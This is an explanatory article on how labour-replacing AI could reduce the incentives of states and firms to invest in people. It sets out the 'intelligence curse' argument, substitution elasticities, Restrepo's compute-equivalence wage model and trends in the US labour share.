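# Labour-replacing AI and the declining need for human work: what it does to the incentives of states and firms

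## What is being claimed about labour-replacing AI?

Labour-replacing AI is artificial intelligence, combined with robots for physical work, that does most paid tasks better, faster or more cheaply than people, so that most human work loses most of its market value. The term describes a whole economy, so a program that takes over part of a lawyer's drafting does not qualify. Since late 2024, essayists, AI researchers and economists have asked how such an economy would change the incentives of states and firms. The central claim is that much of what ordinary people get from powerful organisations depends on people being useful as workers. If machines did the work, states and firms would have less reason to invest in people or yield to their demands, and those who already held wealth and power would become harder to displace.

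### A firm and its clerks

An insurer might employ twenty clerks to process claims, each at $50,000 a year, for a total wage bill of $1 million. The clerks, the office, the land under it, the computers and the electricity are all factors of production, meaning inputs used to make goods and services. The clerks supply labour, which is human mental or physical effort that produces something of value. The office and the software are capital, which consists of things people have built and now use in production.

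Suppose the clerks' department produces $1.5 million of value a year. The clerks receive $1 million of it, or two thirds, and that fraction is the labour share. The other third is the capital share, which includes profits and rents.

Now the insurer gets an offer. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, imagine an AI system in 2030 that does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, a saving of at least 80%. At that price the insurer can replace all twenty clerks for $200,000. What it rents is compute, the computing capacity that chips in data centres supply for running AI. If the output is still worth $1.5 million, $1.3 million now stays with the insurer and $200,000 goes to the AI company and the owners of the data centre. The labour share falls from two thirds to almost nothing. (It doesn't fall quite to zero, because some of the $200,000 pays engineers and technicians.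 Competition would probably also hand part of the saving to customers.)

Drago and Laine contrast this with the laptop. A firm that bought laptops for its analysts got more out of each analyst, but it still needed them because nobody could give a laptop a task in plain English and walk away. In economic terms, an AI system can complement workers, like the laptop, or substitute for them, like the clerks' replacement. The whole argument starts from the assumption that AI will substitute for them.

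### From one essay to a series

The best-known wording of the claim comes from the essayist Rudolf Laine, who published *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* as L Rudolf L (2024) on 28 December 2024. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) Laine assumed labour-replacing AI and asked what would follow. In his summary, people become less important to production compared with everything else that goes into it, which "reduces the incentives for society to care about humans" and makes existing powers "more effective and entrenched".

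"Reduces" is a modest word, but in the body of the same essay Laine makes a much stronger claim, that states and companies will have "no more incentive" to care about humans. The modest claim requires only that a state or firm gain less from people, while the strong one requires that it gain nothing from them and that they have nothing else to offer or threaten. A falling labour share would be evidence for the modest claim but hardly any support for the strong one.

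In January 2025 Luke Drago, in *The Intelligence Curse*, quoted Laine's summary and set out to name the phenomenon and build the evidence for it. The name plays on the "resource curse", the disputed finding that resource wealth tends to worsen government and living standards. Drago's model was the rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and has little need to tax its people's work. He put the chance of AGI within twenty years at better than 90%, and expected the outcome to be locked in one to five years after AI became better, cheaper and more reliable than people at most economic activity.

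Drago and Laine then wrote a joint series. L Rudolf L (2025) announced it on 24 April 2025 in *The Intelligence Curse*, describing most of the content as new and the rest as heavily reworked. Some of the reworking softened Drago's earlier claims. His statement that control over AGI "will be concentrated" in a few hands became "will likely be", and his claim that resource-dependent states leave all but a few people in abject poverty "in most cases" became "in many cases". Drago and Laine also deny that the outcome is inevitable and propose ways to prevent it.

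Others have reached similar conclusions through different arguments. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have stayed aligned with human interests "only because" they needed human participation. This is a stronger historical claim than Laine's, since he counts the need for people as one cause among several. In September 2026, the economist Roger Myerson warned in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that AI could cut the cost of administration and so lead to larger organisations directed by fewer people.

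### The argument in steps

1. **AI becomes a general substitute for labour.** Earlier machines took over particular tasks. Here the compute that processes insurance claims can also answer the telephone and write the insurer's software.

2. **People's work loses market value.** The clerks look for other jobs, but AI does most of those more cheaply as well. An employer who can get the work for $10,000 won't pay $50,000 for it.

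3. **States and firms gain less by investing in people.** The insurer has no reason to train juniors it will never promote. A state that used to recover the cost of a school through its pupils' later output and taxes recovers less. Myerson adds that people themselves would have less reason to pay for their own education. He also points out that a trained employee can demand a higher wage, which gives a firm a further motive to put its money into AI instead.

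4. **People lose leverage.** Leverage is what people can win by withholding something others need. A strike by clerks the insurer no longer employs costs it nothing. Laine applies the same reasoning to a state facing a strike in an important sector or a coup threat from part of its army: it has to care today because it runs on these people's cooperation.

5. **Capital buys results more easily.** A rich investor today must find talented people, judge them and persuade them to come. With labour-replacing AI, the investor pays for compute and runs as many copies of the best system as the money allows.

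6. **Existing holders of wealth and power become entrenched.** Outsiders used to challenge them with talent and effort, and owners can now buy more of both than any outsider can supply.

Substitution both makes people less useful and increases what capital can buy, and neither effect depends on the other, so the items in the numbered list do not form a single causal chain. If a government taxed large fortunes so heavily that no family stayed on top for long, entrenchment would fail, but the insurer would still have no reason to train a clerk. Similarly, power at the top would change hands if AI companies drove one another out of business every ten years, but nobody below would gain leverage.

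Several later steps in the argument could be wrong even if AI does replace most labour. An elected government may keep schools open because parents vote, even if the schools add little to tax revenue. It can therefore still have an incentive to invest in people after their work has lost its market value. Firms also need customers, but Drago and Laine expect this to protect people only briefly, because customers without incomes stop buying.

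People can also keep their leverage after losing their work. Drago thought voters in healthy democracies could overcome the curse. The joint series treats Norway, which had a strong democracy before it found oil, as proof that a state can get part of its income from a resource and still serve its citizens. Laine calls democracy the best thing in people's favour but gives two reasons for worry. By his figure, only about 13% of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy. States that spend on their people may also have to compete with states that put everything into AI.

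Entrenchment depends on who owns the capital when its buying power rises, and on whether political action changes that ownership. Laine does not expect a large reduction in inequality, but he allows that a new political movement might bring one about if it grew quickly among people who no longer have jobs, perhaps with AI helping them coordinate.

More generally, states and firms can also have an incentive and not act on it. Drago and Laine concede that cultures, governments and institutions are strong forces and slow to change, but they hold that material incentives shape social structures in the long run. A critic can accept that and still ask how long the long run is. If constitutions and habits of government withstand these incentives for a century, people have that long to change the incentives.

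### Incentive, leverage and benevolence

The insurer might treat its clerks well for three reasons. The first is an incentive to invest in people, as when it pays for a bookkeeping course because better clerks earn it more money. This incentive applies even if no clerk ever asks for anything. The second is leverage, as when it raises wages because the clerks have threatened to walk out in the busiest week of the year. The third is benevolence, as when the owner keeps an ailing clerk on the payroll out of affection, at a loss and under no pressure.

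In practice, one of these can exist without the other. A ruler who lives on oil money and fears a revolt may hand out benefits to people whose work he doesn't need, so they have leverage although he has no incentive to develop their skills. The feudal lord is close to the reverse case. In Laine's description, he gained from his peasants' work, which gave him a reason to take as much as he could without killing them. So an incentive to keep people productive doesn't guarantee decent treatment. Laine thinks people after labour-replacing AI might be better off than those peasants in one respect, because they would be more irrelevant than useful to exploit.

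Drago argues that powerful organisations have only two reasons to care about people: the return people bring and their effect on the organisation's hold on power. He rules out goodness of heart. Laine gives a more careful account, with three causes of the modern state's concern for its people: moral change since the Enlightenment, greater wealth and better technology, and the state's own interest in a free, prosperous and educated population. AI would strengthen the second cause and have a complicated effect on the first. The argument about labour-replacing AI directly concerns the third. Scott Alexander, in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, restates this part of the argument more cautiously, saying that democracies redistribute "partly" out of geopolitical self-interest, because national power depends on a strong economy.

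If states look after people mainly because they profit from it, labour-replacing AI removes their main reason to do so. If the main reason is now moral conviction, much less changes. Laine borrows Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker, not to their benevolence. He argues that after labour-replacing AI, freedom and plenty would depend on the benevolence of the state or of whoever owned the AI. He doubts that this benevolence would last with nothing else to support it, though he doesn't claim it would be absent.

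### Two misreadings

Laine later added a note to his essay because many readers had read it in ways he did not intend. Some took "capital" to mean just money, a reading his title partly encourages. He uses the word for productive goods together with the money that can pay for them, but his argument depends on the goods. The insurer's new source of output is a data centre full of chips with a power supply, and a state's new source of strength would be the same kind of thing. A reader who thinks only of money is likely to take the essay as advice about personal savings. Laine says he would be sad if anyone took a job in quantitative finance because of it.

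Laine expects large and lasting inequality, both within countries and between them, and other readers took this to be the main worry. His broader concern is humanity's collective position, including whether people can still change the society they live in. In a country where a single ministry owned every data centre and robot and paid every citizen the same generous income, there would be no income inequality, but citizens would have no way to make the ministry listen if it needed nothing from them.

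### What a basic income would and would not fix

The standard answer to mass unemployment from AI is a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. Laine grants that, with sufficiently strong AI, it could end material want. To show how little generosity this might take, he imagines American billionaires spending 1% of their wealth on people abroad. After that wealth had doubled sixteen times (a 65,536-fold increase), the 1% would pay for $500,000 for every person on Earth, which implies a starting fortune of around $6 trillion. This would happen soon if the economy doubled every few months, but it could take very long with slower growth, and Laine accepts that material comfort could then be in doubt too. Drago and Laine are more pessimistic about such payments. They expect tight public finances to limit them, and fear that a state which funded them out of AI taxes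 could fall behind its rivals.

Even if the state pays each former clerk $50,000 a year, the same as the old wage, the clerks lose bargaining power. When they were employed, they could strike or leave for a competitor, and either way the insurer would lose their work. People on a basic income have no work to withhold from the state, so they need some other way to resist if it halves the payment or attaches conditions to it.

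The vote is the most obvious thing that might protect people whose labour is no longer needed. Retired people already live largely on transfers and have no labour to withhold, yet in many democracies they defend their pensions very effectively. This is a real objection to the idea that people without economic value must be powerless, but it is weaker than it looks, because pensioners live in countries whose governments still need everyone else's work. No country has yet had nearly its whole population in the pensioners' position.

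Laine therefore argues that people should secure the benevolence of states while they still have leverage, and should have good grounds for expecting that benevolence to last. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the use of AI, similarly argues that governments should pass the tax before they lose their incentive to do so.

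## When does AI replace workers, and when does it make them more valuable?

A laptop makes an insurance clerk more useful, while the AI system in Drago and Laine's example makes the clerk unnecessary. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily production can swap capital for labour, to place technologies between these extremes. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 5% more, it is 0.5. Accumulating capital raises capital's share of income when the elasticity is above one and lowers it when the elasticity is below one.

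### One economy, four elasticities

The usual way to write this down is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function, which Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, fit to national data. Without their multiplier for general productivity, it is

$$Y=\left[aK^{\rho}+(1-a)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho},\qquad \sigma=\frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour, *a* is the weight on capital and *σ* is the elasticity. If competition pays each factor what one more unit of it would add to output, the labour share is

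$$\frac{(1-a)L^{\rho}}{aK^{\rho}+(1-a)L^{\rho}}$$

Suppose capital has a weight of 0.4 and the economy starts with one unit each of capital and labour. Output is 1 and workers receive 60% of it, whatever the elasticity. Now suppose capital grows to 100 units while labour stays at one. With an elasticity of 0.5, *ρ* is −1, so capital contributes 0.4/100 = 0.004 to the sum in the brackets and labour contributes 0.6. The labour share rises to 0.6/0.604, or about 99%. With an elasticity of 2, *ρ* is 0.5, so capital contributes 0.4 × √100 = 4 and the labour share falls to 0.6/4.6, or about 13%.

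| Elasticity | Output | Labour share | Wage | Wage relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.66 | 99% | 1.64 | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 6.31 | 60% | 3.79 | 6.3 times |
| 2 | 21.16 | 13% | 2.76 | 4.6 times |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 40.60 | 1.5% | 0.60 | unchanged |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the owners have a hundred times as much capital as before, but their total income from it falls from 0.4 to about 0.01. With an elasticity of 2, workers get a small share of an output that is 21 times larger, and the wage is 4.6 times what it was. The labour share can therefore collapse while wages rise rapidly, so a falling labour share alone doesn't show that workers are getting poorer.

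### What it takes for wages to fall

Adding capital never lowers the wage in this function, because more machines per worker leave each worker at least as productive as before. But wages can fall if the technology itself changes. Paul Krugman traces the idea to David Ricardo, who changed his mind and came to believe that the machinery of the Industrial Revolution was hurting workers. In modern terms, Ricardo described capital-biased technological change, which raises demand for capital and reduces demand for labour. If the bias is strong enough, wages fall while total output grows.

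Autor and Kausik interpret the weight *a* as the share of tasks that capital performs, so automation raises it. Suppose it rises from 0.4 to 0.7. With one unit of capital per worker, output stays at 1 and the wage halves, from 0.6 to 0.3. With 100 units of capital per worker and an elasticity of 0.5, the same change nearly doubles the wage, from 1.64 to 3.18, because machines are plentiful and take over tasks where a shortage of workers had limited output.

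Autor and Kausik prove more generally that, under competition and constant returns to scale, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per worker. They estimate that the labour share is above that level in the United States and in all eleven other rich countries they studied, so further automation should raise average wages there. They also estimate that the falling labour share contributed about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. The result doesn't apply when the labour share falls because firms have gained market power, which would lower wages directly. It also describes modest changes from today's position, and labour-replacing AI would be a much larger change.

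*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) treats AI as a third factor of production alongside ordinary capital and labour. In the model, more AI capital lowers the labour share when the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour exceeds 1, but it lowers the wage only when the elasticity exceeds about 3. In the main case, where the elasticity is 2, 10% more AI capital raises workers' productivity by 1.38% and reduces their share of output by 1.03%, so the wage rises by about 0.35%.

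Yango considers an elasticity above 3 empirically implausible. That judgement relies on past data, but *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) points out that existing estimates concern traditional capital, not AI capital. An elasticity measured on lorries and office computers, which needed operators, tells us little about a system that firms buy to replace the operator.

The average wage can be misleading because it can hold steady or rise while total labour income falls. Edhan and Hellman (2026) show in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* that this can happen near full automation, when people fill fewer jobs but average pay in the remaining jobs doesn't fall. For example, a country with only a few thousand human workers, all very well paid, would have a high average wage even though most people earned no wage.

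### Complements in the past, substitutes in the future

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, set off a wide argument about this question in the winter of 2025–26. It responded to Thomas Piketty, whose 2013 book held that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated as the rich accumulate capital. That mechanism needs an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one, and Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong to assume it for the past. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as hammers multiplied, the return on each one fell and wages rose.

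Oberfield and Raval studied firms and industries and found that extra capital loses its value quickly. Bentolila and Saint-Paul compared technologically advanced countries and found that capital's share of income was smaller where there was more capital per worker. Knoblach and colleagues reviewed 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and found that capital is not highly substitutable for labour, a result that was very robust, at least for the United States. Autor and Kausik later estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for their eleven other countries pooled, though the second estimate is too imprecise to rule out a value of one.

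Trammell and Patel add two indirect arguments. First, inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which makes sense only if labour is in short supply. With a hundred workers and a thousand equivalent robots, a 1% improvement to the robots would be worth ten times as much as a 1% improvement to the workers. Second, if machines had been able to multiply without more workers, each advance in technology should have permanently raised the growth rate, but the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady pace for centuries.

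This is a strong case about the past, but *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) warns that the elasticity is contested and "may not be a stable structural object at all", partly because economists cannot always add up very different machines into one coherent quantity of capital. Instability would help Trammell and Patel's argument about the future, however, because they expect the elasticity to change. They argue that automating all work would be so valuable that somebody will eventually do it, and that robots which can work without people will stay useful as they multiply. A growing share of income would then go to the robots' owners.

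Historical estimates can neither confirm nor refute that prediction. It depends on what Trammell and Patel call full automation, in which machines can make every good or a close substitute for it and capital is abundant. People might still have jobs in such an economy, possibly with high wages, but their work would not be needed to produce the things they value.

Brian Albrecht, chief economist at the International Center for Law & Economics, finds it plausible that AI will make it easier to replace labour with capital. But in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he argues that Trammell and Patel jump straight to a capital share of 100%, when a rising share might go from 30% to 70% and stop there. For capital to keep accumulating, each new machine must earn enough to cover its loss of value and reward savers for waiting. Albrecht suggests that AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year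 and savers might want a 3% return, so the next machine would always have to earn at least 33% a year, however many machines already existed.

In a production function with an elasticity of 2, the return on extra capital starts at 40% and falls towards 16%, but never below it. If investors require a 33% return, they stop investing at about two units of capital, and the labour share settles near 52%. If they accept 20%, they stop at 36 units, with a labour share of 20%. They keep investing as the labour share falls towards zero only if they accept less than 16%. These percentages depend on the units chosen, but Albrecht is right that an elasticity above one doesn't determine how far the labour share falls, because that also depends on the return investors require.

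His argument from obsolescence is weaker than it looks, though. Suppose a chip loses a quarter of its value each year because an equally capable new one costs a quarter less. If the chip costs $100 today, it must earn about $28 in its first year to cover the $25 of lost value and pay the savers $3. Ten years on, an equally capable chip would cost less than $6 and need to earn less than $2. That is the same percentage of its price, but a given amount of computing has to earn less each year, so investors have reason to keep adding more. Accumulation would have to end for some other reason, such as a shortage of land or energy.

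When capital and labour are perfect substitutes, labour can still earn a wage. In the last row of the table, the wage stays at 0.6, and the labour share falls only because capital has grown a hundredfold. If a robot does a job 1% more cheaply than a person, the person can keep the job by accepting 1% less pay. Albrecht, who describes perfect substitution as a second route to a zero labour share, is therefore wrong that it makes labour worthless regardless of how much capital there is.

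### Restrepo's economy of tasks

An economy-wide elasticity sums up a huge number of separate decisions about who or what should do each piece of work. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, starts from those decisions. In the model that Restrepo (2025) set out in *We Won’t be Missed*, either people or compute can do any kind of work:

$$X=L+\frac{Q}{c}$$

*X* is how much of one kind of work gets done, *L* and *Q* are the labour and compute assigned to it, and *c* is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labour. For physical work, Restrepo counts the machines' energy together with the compute.

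The argument's first premise is that the economy develops AGI, meaning that *c* eventually becomes finite for every kind of work. A high *c* means that replacing a person is possible but takes a lot of compute. Restrepo thinks *c* is finite even for work that relies on a therapist's human touch, because enough compute could make up for its absence in other ways. The second premise is that total compute is finite at any moment but grows without limit. He also assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale, so that doubling every kind of work doubles output.

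Restrepo then divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science, has to expand or become ever more expensive if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount without holding up growth or becoming ever more valuable. He suggests that hospitality, the arts, judicial work and perhaps academic economics are supplementary.

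Under his premises, AI ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, alone or alongside people. The number of people is limited, so as the rest of the economy expanded, the price of bottleneck work that only people did would rise until using compute was cheaper. Some supplementary work may stay entirely with people.

### From multiplying to adding

A made-up economy shows what happens to wages. It has 100 workers and two bottleneck tasks, producing energy and delivering goods. Its output is the square root of the product of the amounts of energy work and delivery work. Without compute, 50 workers do each task, output is 50 and each worker earns 0.5.

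Now add 10,000 units of compute, each of which can do as much energy work as one person but cannot make deliveries. All 100 people move to deliveries. Output is √(10,000 × 100) = 1,000, and in a competitive market workers earn half of it, or 5 each. Their pay is ten times what it was before because compute raises the value of making deliveries, which only people can do.

Then AI learns to make deliveries, at four units of compute for each unit of human work. A person who makes a delivery now frees up four units of compute for use elsewhere, so a worker counts as four units of compute. The economy has an effective total of 10,000 + 4 × 100 = 10,400 units, and with the best division between the tasks its output is 10,400/4 = 2,600. The formula has changed from a product into a sum:

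$$Y=\tfrac{1}{4}(Q+4L)$$

Restrepo's central result is that once AI can do all bottleneck work and compute is abundant, output becomes additive in compute and labour, and each worker earns the value of the compute that would replace them. He shows that this holds for any initial production function that meets his assumptions. In the example, the wage is 1, and it stays at 1 even if compute grows a millionfold.

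This ceiling also applies to pay for supplementary work. If a waiter's pay rose above the cost of the compute needed to replace the waiter, restaurants would automate the job. Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo argues most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. In the paper itself, this is an "intriguing possibility" about much of today's work, and the jobs that survive this way pay less than the compute needed to replace the worker would cost.

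The change from multiplying to adding also removes workers' leverage. While only people could make deliveries, a strike by half the workers would have cut output by 29%, and a general strike would have stopped the economy. Once AI can do both tasks, a general strike cuts output by less than 4%, from 2,600 to 2,500. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but "In the AGI world, we would not be missed." The workers still earn twice what they earned before there was any compute, so a decent wage is not evidence that people could still win concessions by refusing to work.

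Whether workers gain from full automation depends on what it is compared with. Restrepo proves that total wages end up at least as high as in an economy with no compute. In the example, workers end up earning 1 each, compared with 0.5 without compute and 5 when AI could do only half the tasks. In *Discussion*, a published comment on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that a gain relative to no automation doesn't show that workers would gain by moving from today's partial automation to full automation.

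How wages change also depends on whether AI can do every task before compute becomes plentiful. If AI could make deliveries from the beginning but compute were scarce, firms would leave deliveries to people until there were 400 units of compute. Wages would rise gradually from 0.5 to 1 and stay there. If compute became plentiful first, wages would climb to 5 and then drop suddenly to 1 when AI learned the last task. In Restrepo's general analysis, wages also follow a smooth path when compute is the constraint and a jagged one when AI's abilities are.

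### How fast could the labour share fall?

Since wages stay tied to a fixed amount of compute while total compute grows, the labour share tends to zero. Restrepo puts an upper bound on it:

$$\text{labour share}\le\frac{\text{compute equivalent of all human work}}{\text{total compute}+\text{compute equivalent of all human work}}$$

Restrepo measures compute in flops, or basic arithmetic operations per second. Estimates for a human brain run from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ flops. At the higher figure, the work of all eight billion people is equivalent to 8 × 10²⁷ flops. He puts the world's current computing capacity at about 10²¹ flops, using a 2023 estimate. The bound is then above 99.9999%, which is practically no constraint. It falls to 50% when total compute reaches 8 × 10²⁷ flops, eight million times current capacity, and to about 1% when compute is a hundred times larger than that.

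If compute doubled every year, going from 10²¹ to the 50% mark would take about 23 years, and reaching 1% would take less than seven more. With the lower estimate for the brain, the 50% mark would come after about 16 years. The bound therefore permits a long period in which little has to change, followed by a very fast decline. These figures are rough because nobody knows whether AI will need more or less compute than a brain to do the same work. Restrepo mentions an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ flops, which would make the labour share too small to measure.

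Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute will keep growing as the second premise requires. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% around 2000 to 4% in 2015–2018. Specialised AI chips have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Higher spending can offset this slowdown for a time. Yango cites an estimate that American spending on AI compute grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025. But spending cannot keep growing that much faster than the economy for long, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster too.

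Thompson and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do. It found that people would remain cheaper for many of those tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. This is a good reason to doubt a quick transition, but it doesn't affect the result about where a world with AGI and unlimited compute would end up.

### Does comparative advantage protect workers?

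A common reassurance about AI also goes back to Ricardo. According to his principle of comparative advantage, someone who is worse at everything can still gain by specialising in what they are least bad at and trading for the rest. On this view, people would always have something useful to do, even if AI surpassed them at every task.

Suppose that in an hour a server can process 1,000 insurance claims or give two piano lessons, while a person can process ten claims or give one lesson. Each lesson means 500 fewer claims processed if the server teaches but only ten fewer if the person does, so the person should teach. If the server rents for $40 an hour, an AI lesson costs $20, and a human teacher who is no better can't charge more. If the rent falls to $1, the most the teacher can charge is 50 cents. The teacher's comparative advantage, which is the same in both cases, determines who should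 do which job, but the pay depends on the price of the alternative.

Restrepo adds that even in tasks where people have a comparative advantage, AI can do part of the work. When a very large country trades with a very small one, the large country may produce both goods, because the small one cannot supply enough. In his model, AI is the large country. It makes deliveries alongside the human drivers, and its costs determine the price of a delivery.

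The principle does offer some protection. Trammell compares people to Italians, who collect a small part of the world's income but earn more than they would if they were alone in the world. A wage of 50 cents would be no hardship if everything the teacher bought had also become forty times cheaper. This is in effect what happens in Restrepo's model, because it assumes that people and compute are the only scarce inputs, and the protection depends on that assumption.

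### Bottlenecks that stay human

Restrepo's conclusion would fail if even one bottleneck task remained permanently human. The workers who made all the deliveries got half of output, and their wage kept rising as compute grew. A task could remain a human bottleneck only if no finite amount of compute could do it and the economy could not grow without more of it.

Thompson and colleagues give athletes as a plausible example of people whom compute cannot replace, since human struggle is part of what spectators pay for. Thompson and colleagues don't think this weakens their model much, because AI needs to automate only enough tasks for output to grow without limit, and an economy can grow without more athletes. Trammell and Patel argue that if wages for a task rise without limit, building a machine to do it eventually becomes profitable, however expensive the machine is.

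A preference for human-made services could still keep the labour share high without holding up production. Trammell took this possibility seriously in a later essay for the research group Forethought, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He imagines consumers whose satisfaction depends on machine-made goods, *K*, and on human services such as concerts, *L*:

$$u=10(1-e^{-K})+(1-e^{-L})$$

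Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services at most one, so these consumers have only a mild taste for human services. If the quantity of human services stays at one unit while machine-made goods multiply, the share of income spent on human services rises from about 9% with one unit of machine-made goods to 52% with five and nearly 99% with ten. The share rises because, once people have almost everything they want from machines, even doubling their machine-made goods is worth less to them than a human service such as a concert.

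Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall towards zero. His main reason is that the example keeps the list of machine-made goods fixed, whereas intelligent machines could keep inventing new goods for themselves to make. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have argued that people would tire of horses, cheese and yurts and eventually spend all their money on songs, but people went on to invent cars and telephones. People's time is also limited, so going to a human concert means giving up an evening of machine-made entertainment that may be far better.

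Trammell also cites Hubmer's study of the recent American economy, which found that richer households spent a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, yet the labour share fell because new technology kept creating further uses for capital. This is the best evidence in the essay, although it comes from a period when machines could rarely match the quality of human services. Trammell's other comparisons are looser. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today as new drinks appeared, but people may be more attached to human company than to a particular soda. He concedes that we may never pay less to watch people play football than to watch robots do it.

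This market would have to grow a lot. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of American GDP, and the sector's wages are less than 0.6% of GDP. Teaching, nursing and restaurants would add a great deal if customers kept insisting on human workers. Even then, most of the income might go to a few stars. Performers would also have limited leverage, because their strikes cannot interrupt the supply of food or power.

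### When people and machines need the same land and energy

Restrepo uses a thought experiment to prove that workers as a group are no worse off than in an economy without compute. They could always withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so competition cannot push total wages below that level. He acknowledges that the proof fails if production depends on another finite resource. People in the zone would need land to farm and energy to heat their houses, and they would have to outbid the AI economy for both.

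A tenant farmer who grows crops worth $50,000 a year on ten acres, at a rent of $2,000 an acre, has $30,000 left as pay for their work. If data centres and solar farms push the rent up to $5,000 an acre and crop prices stay the same, the farmer has nothing left, despite being as productive as before. If scarce land raises food prices, the farmer's income recovers somewhat, but everyone who lives on a wage pays more for food. In both cases, wages can fall below what people need to live on, and comparative advantage does not prevent this.

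Restrepo thinks the danger is limited, partly because AI would also help expand the supply of energy and usable land. He also notes that wages and land income combined would still rise. But the gain would go to landlords, so it would do little for tenants. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources now account for around 5% of world income, and they see few signs of an increase. They expect the share to stay low for perhaps a long time, then approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories ever fill the world.

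## How far have work and income already shifted from people to machines?

In the third quarter of 2026, American workers received 52.7% of the value that businesses outside farming produced. That is the lowest labour share since the official series began in 1947, according to revised figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The share was 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000, as Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* notes, so workers now receive about eleven cents less of every dollar of output. Restrepo's model predicts that the labour share will fall as AI takes over work, but it can also fall for other reasons, and most of this fall happened before anyone could buy AI that did an office worker's job.

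### How statisticians divide the income

The Bureau calculates labour's share by dividing what workers earned, including benefits, by the value of output. The figure covers about three quarters of the economy and leaves out farms, private households, nonprofit organisations and general government. A chief executive's salary and a cleaner's both count as labour income, so the figure doesn't measure inequality among workers.

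Self-employed people's income is the hardest to divide between labour and capital. A plumber's income is partly pay for work and partly a return on the van and tools, and no record separates the two. *Estimating the US labor share*, the Bureau's guide to its method, explains that the Bureau values self-employed people's hours at the average employee's hourly pay and treats the rest of their income as capital income. If employees average $45 an hour and a plumber makes $150,000 from 2,000 hours of work, the Bureau would count $90,000 as labour income and $60,000 as capital income. If the plumber got better at the job and made $200,000 from the same hours, the Bureau would count the extra $50,000 entirely as capital income.

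In the 1980s the method erred in the other direction. For 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987, it credited the self-employed with more labour income than they earned in total, which implied that their capital was losing money. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin calculated in 2013 that the method had produced about a third of the measured decline in the labour share up to that time. An OECD paper, *Accounting for the self-employed in labour share estimates*, instead matched self-employed Americans with employees of the same sex, age group, industry and education, which raised the estimated American labour share by 2.5 percentage points.

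Depreciation matters even more. Output includes everything businesses produce, even the part that only replaces worn-out machines and buildings. DiSalvo and York, in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America’s Income*, object that nobody receives that part as income. The two economists, who work at the Tax Foundation, a think tank, calculate that depreciation takes nearly 17 cents of every dollar of gross American income, and that taxes on production and corporate profits take almost ten more. Removing both gives a very different picture:

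| Measure for the second quarter of 2026 | Labour share |
|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, businesses outside farming | 52.8% |
| Employees' pay as a share of gross income, whole economy | 50.4% |
| Employees' pay as a share of net income | 68.3% |
| The same, with all income of the self-employed added | 77.4% |

Employees received about 69% of net income in the late 1940s and about 75% in the 1970s, so the current level has a precedent by this measure. DiSalvo and York conclude that headlines calling it a "record low" are misleading. That criticism is fair, but their figures also show a shift towards capital this century. Profits, interest and rent rose from 17% of net income in 2000 to 22.6% in 2026, with the largest jump in 2020 and 2021.

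Net income better measures who is getting richer, but gross output has an advantage for the argument about labour-replacing AI because it includes depreciation. When an insurer replaces its clerks with rented compute, part of the rent covers the chips' loss of value. That part makes no owner richer, but it no longer goes to the clerks either, and the insurer depends on them less. Because AI chips lose value quickly, the gap between the two measures will probably widen.

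Small movements in the official labour share series deserve little attention because the figures are revised. In May 2026 Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search company, reported a labour share of 54.1% for the first quarter, which the Bureau later revised to 53.7%.

Comparisons between countries are harder still. *Getting Income Shares Right* shows that a common calculation puts national labour shares anywhere between about 5% and 80%, largely because it undercounts the labour income of the self-employed. In a country with many family farmers and street traders, a low figure may just mean that few people have an employer. Once the paper corrects for this, the data look broadly consistent with similar labour shares everywhere. The direction of change is clearer than the levels. Karabarbounis and Neiman examined more than 50 countries and found a widespread decline in labour shares,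 so the American fall isn't purely a result of American politics or statistical methods.

### A decline that started before AI

The labour share stayed around 63% through the late 20th century and fell below 60% for the first time in 2005. In June 2026, *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, put it 1.6 percentage points below its pre-pandemic level. It has dropped further since then, so about three of the eleven points lost since 2000 came after the pandemic began, and the other eight came too early for chatbots to have caused them.

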